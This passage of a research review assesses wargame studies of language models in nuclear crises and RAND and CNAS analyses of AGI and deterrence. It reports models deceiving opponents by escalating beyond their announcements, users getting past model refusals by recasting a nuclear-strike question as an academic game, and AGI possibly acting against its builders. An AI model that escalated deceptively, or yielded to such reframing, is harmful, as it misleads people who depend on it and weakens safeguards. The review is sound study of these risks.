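| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Accounts of the study differ on what happened in "95 per cent" of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure for nuclear signals and threats. Payne's paper uses it both for games where the two sides exchanged nuclear signals and for games where at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Both can be true, since 95 per cent of 21 games is about 20. In one game without nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and never went beyond signalling.

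All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. These cases illustrate how an accident can turn a limited escalation into all-out war, but they do not show that such accidents are likely, because Payne set the odds himself.

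Payne's study had no human players, so it can't show that the models were more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. AI Frontiers nevertheless quotes a New York Post headline that made this claim, and describes the headline as accurate. Payne does cite better evidence for the comparison. In an earlier simulated crisis between the United States and China, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

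In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The furthest any model backed down was to return to the starting position, which happened in about 7 per cent of moves.

The models also misled each other. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when stakes were low, but at higher levels of escalation it usually went further than announced. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. Gemini then predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces, just before GPT-5.2 launched the tactical strikes that became an all-out war.

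Adding a deadline to the games changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than any other model's. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and lost every such game against another model. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight. A model that looks cautious in one test can evidently behave very differently in another, which is a good reason not to rely on a single test of a military system.

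On the last turn before the deadline, GPT-5.2 had no later turns in which to recover, but it didn't have to think any faster than on the first turn. The deadline result is therefore not evidence that short decision times cause escalation. GPT-5.2's position resembled that of a government whose chance to act is disappearing, which is a real danger in a crisis, but it differed from that of a president who has six minutes to judge a radar warning.

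### What the game rewarded

The rules help explain why the models escalated. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. For example, if one side mobilizes troops and the other uses a tactical nuclear weapon, the second gains ground. A large enough lead ends the game. Both sides lose forces in the fighting, but a model that concedes while its opponent presses on will probably lose the game.

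The rules for ending a game are an even bigger problem for studying strategic stability. Under Payne's rules, mutual destruction occurs only if both sides choose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. A side that gains enough territory wins at once, and its opponent gets no further turn to retaliate. Two games ended at the deadline with a winning nuclear strike. A secure second-strike capability is meant to make that kind of victory impossible, so the games are a poor test of whether it would deter the models.

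The briefings also encouraged escalation. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, and some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again. The models often repeated this language in their reasoning. Payne replies that every model played both sides and kept its own style, and that the same briefings produced very different games. This is good evidence that the profiles didn't determine everything, but it doesn't show that the models would use nuclear weapons as often under a different briefing, because every game used the same two profiles.

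Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios' other features. Those features included a threat to a regime's survival and fear of a first strike, which might lead a leader to escalate even without a deadline. If deadlines had no effect on GPT-5.2's results, a split between games with and without deadlines as lopsided as the one Payne found would still occur about 6 per cent of the time. The change in the model's use of nuclear weapons is harder to attribute to chance.

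*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports on a different set of AI simulations. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining, whereas every one of Payne's games had a winner. Limited nuclear use occurred in both sets of simulations, which makes the evidence that models will resort to it slightly stronger. How the wars ended seems to depend much more on how the simulations were designed.

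Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, criticize Payne's experiment in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). They think Payne's paper is more careful than the headlines about it, but argue that games between language models provide data about language models and very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. They aren't surprised that the models escalate and, like Saalman, blame the training texts, because few strategists have written about how to accept defeat or stop a nuclear war after it has begun. They add that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, in statements that models can be trained on, but discuss their doubts in private.

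This is plausible, but it doesn't account for the differences between the models. All three were presumably trained on much the same strategists, yet GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself without using a nuclear weapon, while Claude against Claude reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Something else must matter, and Payne guesses that it is training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer rewards the ones they prefer. He suggests that this training made GPT-5.2 restrained until a deadline overrode the restraint, though he can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training data. Panda and Reddie describe him as suggesting nearly the reverse, that the training makes models escalate.

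Later experiments have begun to vary one factor at a time. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models advise a state called Alpha, the only one with nuclear weapons. The researchers fix the first nine rounds of the crisis and ask each model for a single decision in the tenth. They change only the language of the prompt, so any difference in the answers must come from the language and not from earlier moves. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also tests frontier models on proliferation and arms control.

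### Why a leader is different from an adviser

Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His experiment is relevant to decision support only indirectly, because he asked the models to play the leader, with a personality, a reputation to protect and the power to act. A staff officer would more likely ask a model to list the options or predict the enemy's response. A model that chooses a nuclear strike when playing an ambitious premier may not recommend one when asked for a balanced assessment.

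The wording of a request can affect whether a model answers it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike. All nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A president who asked bluntly might therefore get no answer from a model that uses nuclear weapons freely in a wargame. The result also shows how easily a user can get around a refusal by rewording the request.

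The experiments also leave out the human leader, and the risk of nuclear use depends heavily on whether leaders follow a model's advice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model recommends nuclear use in 90 of 100 crises, and a leader who would never otherwise consider it follows one such recommendation in 100. Nuclear weapons would be used in about one crisis in 100. A second model recommends nuclear use in only five of 100 crises, but leaders trust it and follow that advice half the time. Nuclear weapons would then be used in two or three crises in 100, although the second model would look far safer in a test like Payne's.

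What a model recommends probably affects how much a leader heeds it. A leader would soon learn to ignore a model that recommended nuclear strikes all the time, but would find it harder to dismiss a model that had given sensible advice for years, even in a crisis where it was wrong. Automation bias and Horowitz's account of trust both concern this relationship. A game without human players can't measure it, or the influence that SIPRI describes on what a leader knows.

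Payne's results only weakly support the claim that AI advisers push leaders towards action. They show that some models readily escalate when the rules reward it, which is a reason to test any model before a crisis staff uses it.

### What human players can add

An experiment on AI advice needs human players but could have a simple design. Researchers could give some teams a model that tends to recommend escalation, others one that tends to recommend restraint, and the rest no model, then compare what the teams did and how often they followed the advice. None of the experiments described here did this. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) recommends experimental wargames for studying decision-support AI in nuclear crises, but notes that these systems are classified or do not yet exist. Researchers would therefore have to guess how the systems work.

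Panda and Reddie think wargames are useful mainly for showing how and why people reach their decisions, which players can explain afterwards. The CSIS player who feared making Purple's algorithms worse, for example, gave a reason that was not among the options the researchers had offered. Games can also change minds. Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that shocked its participants. According to the European Leadership Network, it helped turn American policy away from the belief that nuclear escalation could be controlled.

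Repeated games with random assignment can test whether one factor changes behavior. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran such games with officers, officials and academics from several countries, and gave some of them a way to hack their opponent's nuclear command system. Schwartz and Horowitz report that many used it, and that in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this capability launched a nuclear attack. This is the best experimental support for the fear, common to CNAS, SIPRI and the Chinese scholars, that vulnerable command systems invite attack. The games concerned hacking in general, though, so the result applies to AI only if AI makes such weaknesses easier to find.

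Those percentages are not forecasts, because players who know the exercise will end that afternoon may take nuclear risks that a president would not. Most players have also never held a job like the one they are playing. Comparisons between groups are more trustworthy than the totals, because both groups play under the same artificial conditions. But those comparisons apply to a real crisis only if the factor being tested affects frightened people the same way it affects calm ones, and there is little reason to assume this is true of trust in a machine's advice.

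## RAND and CNAS on far more capable AI

Payne tested existing models, but since 2025 RAND and CNAS have also studied what future artificial general intelligence (AGI) might do. Geist and Lohn largely set superintelligent machines aside in 2018, but RAND's list of Geist's publications includes a 2025 paper on the subject, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*.

AGI is harder to assess than a single application. An analyst can ask whether software that finds missile launchers makes a first strike easier, but one AGI system might design a better sensor, look for flaws in a command network and plan the logistics of a war. The newer studies therefore examine who will get AGI, how quickly, and what everyone else will do in the meantime. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, excludes narrow tools such as image recognition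 and covers only frontier systems that plan, reason and coordinate.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend not to call the whole AI competition an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. This makes the concept of arms race stability hard to apply, since two governments can't agree to cap their number of AGIs as they might cap warheads.

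### RAND's five problems

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented RAND's framework to a US Senate subcommittee. He based his testimony on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. Mitre asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could match a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent. He then described five problems:

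- AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive advantage.
- It might shift the balance of power towards the states that adopt it best.
- It might teach nonexperts to make dangerous weapons.
- It might act independently, against the intentions of the people who built it.
- The pursuit of AGI might itself cause instability.

On instability, Mitre argues that a race for superiority could cause a conflict instead of deterring one. Governments' beliefs about AGI could matter as much as its capabilities. A government that expects its rival to gain a lasting advantage by getting AGI first might strike early or build up its forces, even if that expectation is wrong. Geist and Lohn made the same argument about missile tracking, but beliefs about AGI may be even harder to correct, because a tracking system has a known purpose, while even a developer may not know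 what weapons its AGI could help design.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't retaliate with a cyberattack. But a nuclear power hit by such an attack could still launch its missiles unless the attack also disabled its nuclear command system. The example therefore doesn't show that AGI could defeat a second strike.

The idea of wonder weapons is also in some tension with that of a slower shift in power. Citing Horowitz's earlier work, Mitre says military history suggests that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. If that holds for AGI, a state that comes second by a few months has less to fear and less reason to attack. Mitre doesn't estimate which outcome is more likely.

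NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk by Mitre, adds that progress on one problem can make another worse. For example, a government that fears a rival's wonder weapon might speed up its own research, which would alarm the rival and leave less time to make sure people could control the result.

RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, examines how competition for AGI, particularly between the United States and China, might affect stability. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants considered how Washington should respond if China might reach AGI first. Their views on first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered options that could help American AI but weaken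 strategic and crisis stability. This supports Mitre's point about beliefs, but only modestly, because the participants were discussing a scenario rather than making real government decisions.

### CNAS's four phases

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, defines AGI as AI that can perform at human level on a wide variety of tasks. Some definitions are much stricter and require AI to match the best people in every intellectual field. Under Stokes's definition, a state could have AGI without having anything that threatened a rival's submarines.

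Stokes assumes a world where AGI exists or is imminent, without predicting whether it will arrive, and describes five ways it could change the balance between the United States and China. It could increase economic growth, give one country more influence over global information, create new military capabilities, escape human control, or have wider political effects. He also doubts that China is pursuing AGI as single-mindedly as Silicon Valley is, though AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities.

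Stokes then divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. For crisis stability, the second phase looks the most dangerous, because the country that is behind may think it has one last chance to act. GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive in a similar position, when Payne's games had a deadline. Stokes warns that the phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. That could remove the obvious moment to attack, but it could also lead a government to wrongly think the moment had come.

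Stokes thinks AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because it would have to do useful things more cheaply than the alternatives, which might sometimes prove unworkable. Even so, he thinks the race and the arrival of AGI could increase the risk of military conflict or disaster in several ways. His assessment, like the one in CNAS's 2023 report, concerns war in general rather than nuclear stability specifically.

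His recommendations include diplomatic channels with China and a better way to track progress towards AGI. He also wants the United States to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Holding the exercise would not mean deciding to attack, and it might persuade officials that intervention is a bad idea. But if Beijing heard about the exercise, it would have a good reason to hide its most advanced work, making that work harder to track.

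### The dispute over a second strike

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by helping a state locate its rival's nuclear forces, by giving it autonomous weapons that could quickly destroy command systems, and by speeding up military decisions. It argues that racing to AGI makes these dangers worse because it leaves less time for safety work and negotiation. The paper's evidence comes partly from Geist and Lohn, Horowitz, and Rivera's experiment with language models, so it doesn't independently confirm their fears. AGI adds the possibility of much faster scientific progress in every relevant field at once.

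*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another. In a separate post, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale writes that the attacker would have to destroy almost all of the enemy's silos, mobile launchers and missile submarines, so that whatever survived could not do unacceptable damage.

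In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani emphasize the obstacles. As Rodriguez summarizes their view, even a state with a massive lead in AGI can't fully impose its will on an enemy that can still retaliate with a devastating nuclear strike. Pimpale would probably accept that, but differs from them on how likely AI is to take away the enemy's ability to retaliate.

### Finding the forces

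Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made a century's progress, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines had gone on its first patrol. One possible advance is a better magnetic sensor using superconductors, which are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull. Superconductors that work at higher temperatures would be easier to use at sea. SIPRI's 2020 study gave reliance on sound as one reason submarines are hard to find, and a network of magnetic sensors would not rely on it. AI has shown some promise in the search for higher-temperature superconductors, but Pruet and colleagues report no confirmed breakthrough.

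Physics would limit even a very good magnetic sensor. Far from a submarine, its magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive can detect it only about ten times farther away. The more sensitive sensor also picks up more of the natural background. Ten times the range would still greatly help the searcher, since each sensor would cover 100 times the area.

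The time needed to build hardware is probably a stronger reason for doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a submarine-tracking network needs 15 years of research and another 15 years of construction and deployment. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the whole project still takes 16.5 years, more than half the original 30. AGI might speed up construction too, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. Thousands of sensors in the ocean would also be hard to hide, and a rival that noticed them would have years to respond. The research might give less warning. Pruet and colleagues think AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre that outsiders can barely observe.

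Countermeasures are the other main reason for doubt. According to Rodriguez's summary, AI could plausibly improve targeting, but physics and countermeasures would severely limit the gains. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a RAND report with a similar conclusion about battlefields, where the fog of war might even thicken despite AI that combines data from many sensors. But this argument is strongest when both sides have similar AI. If only the attacker had AGI, as Pimpale worries, the defender would be designing decoys with inferior software.

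### Attacking the command system

A cyberattack could stop retaliation by blocking the launch order, without the attacker having to find any missiles. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He thinks AI will make strategic results more likely, mainly by easing the shortage of human experts. The million programmers Mitre describes would end that shortage.

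Far more capable AI would not necessarily give an attacker a way into a nuclear command network. If the network has no connection to the internet, the attacker needs an insider, a compromised supplier or some other route. The attacker would also have to disable many separate command systems at the same moment. It could not rehearse on the real network without risking discovery, and it might learn that the attack had failed only when missiles were on their way. Russia may also have Perimetr as a backup command system.

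An attack that delays or confuses a command system is much more plausible than one that prevents retaliation altogether. It could still be very dangerous, because the victim might think it was the start of a first strike.

By early 2026, AI developers were reporting unusually rapid progress in cyber skills. In February, Pruet and colleagues used cyber skills as their example of "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily capable in a narrow field. This makes Sulmeyer's argument about expert labor more believable, but it is not evidence that AI can break into a nuclear command system. A model that finds flaws in software it can reach may still be unable to get into an isolated network, understand specialized military equipment, or block every route for a launch order long enough to matter.

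### Stopping the warheads that survive

AGI might also help a state intercept weapons that survived its first strike. The software Jiang describes, which distinguishes warheads from decoys, would make each interceptor more useful. According to the RAND report that ScienceBlog describes, AI and robotics could let a country field a larger force at a lower total cost. If this applied to interceptors as well as aircraft, large defences might become affordable.

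But a defence against nuclear weapons has to be almost perfect. Suppose 400 warheads survive a first strike, and the attacker wants a 90 per cent chance that none gets through. If the interceptions are independent, the defence must have about a 99.97 per cent chance of stopping each warhead. If only 20 warheads survive, the required chance is about 99.5 per cent. An attacker willing to lose a few cities could accept a less reliable defence, though few leaders would take that risk.

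Interceptors also take time to manufacture. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that a country could quickly turn an advantage in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength still depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons. While one side builds interceptors, the other can build more missiles or choose weapons that avoid the defence, such as Russia's underwater drone Poseidon. The other side could probably still retaliate, but there would be an arms race.

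These doubts are less convincing when an attacker can combine all three methods. If better tracking lets the attacker destroy 90 per cent of a force of 1,000 warheads, a cyberattack stops half of the rest from launching, and missile defence intercepts 90 per cent of those that do launch, only five get through, even though none of the three methods is close to perfect. Pruet and colleagues observe that frontier models have tended to improve at many tasks at once, so a country that led in one of these areas might well lead in all of them. Even then, its leaders would have to trust three untested systems to work on the same day.

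### How large a lead is enough

The size of the attacker's lead may matter more than whether it has AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a state with very advanced AI might defeat a country with today's AI, but not one that is only slightly behind. In their illustration, a state at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15, although no single step between levels would be decisive.

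They also doubt that anyone could keep such a lead. Rivals can train their own models on a leading model's answers, or steal the model itself. On one five-level cybersecurity scale, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, while keeping out the most capable states requires level 5. But if AI learned to improve its own training methods, the leader might pull away before anyone could copy it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as an open question.

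A successful disarming strike against the United States or Russia seems unlikely in the first years after AGI appears, when software may have improved enormously but most sensors, missiles and interceptors are still the old ones. The reasons for doubt get weaker as new hardware enters service, and they are weaker from the start for countries with small arsenals.

### Attacking before a rival gets AGI

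A government might start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI even if AGI could never defeat a second strike. Pruet and colleagues argue that the weaker state loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI improves gradually, but that attacking may look like the lesser evil if a rival is about to gain a sudden, decisive advantage. Secure nuclear forces therefore also reduce the incentive to attack, because a state that is confident it can retaliate has less to fear from losing the race.

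*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also warns of preventive war and calls "mutual assured AI malfunction" probably the most widely discussed response to the problem. As Hatz explains it, each power could attack the other's critical AI infrastructure, which would deter both from trying to dominate through superintelligence. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but each power would be threatening to attack a nuclear-armed rival's territory in response to research, rather than in retaliation for an attack. The attacker would also have to judge how advanced that research was, which outsiders may be unable to see.

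Some of RAND's newer work uses game theory. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a game in which the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, regardless of what its rival does. Another RAND model suggests that incentives will keep favoring faster development until countries find a way to coordinate.

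Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum analyse a similar game, but lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race, to reflect the risks of a race. The table shows what each country gets, with country A's payoff first.

| | B doesn't race | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't race | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 (originally 2, 2) |

With these numbers, racing is still the better choice whatever the other country does, because 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Greater danger alone therefore doesn't remove the incentive to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also rely on the claim that one country's choice influences the other's. If B copied A's choice 80 per cent of the time, the original payoffs would make racing and restraint equally good for A. With the lower payoff, that figure falls to 67 per cent. They warn against taking the exact payoffs seriously, but their case depends on how strongly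 one country's choice influences the other's. Their argument is reasonable if governments can see and respond to each other's restraint, but weak if the important research is secret.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. They draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War. Well-protected data centres, for example, could reduce the reward for sabotage much as missile submarines reduced the reward for striking first.

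This strategy has the advantage of not requiring the United States to trust China or to know when AGI will arrive. It could still alarm China, depending on the countermeasures. Backup power for data centres would not threaten China, but better missile defence would give it another reason to enlarge its arsenal.
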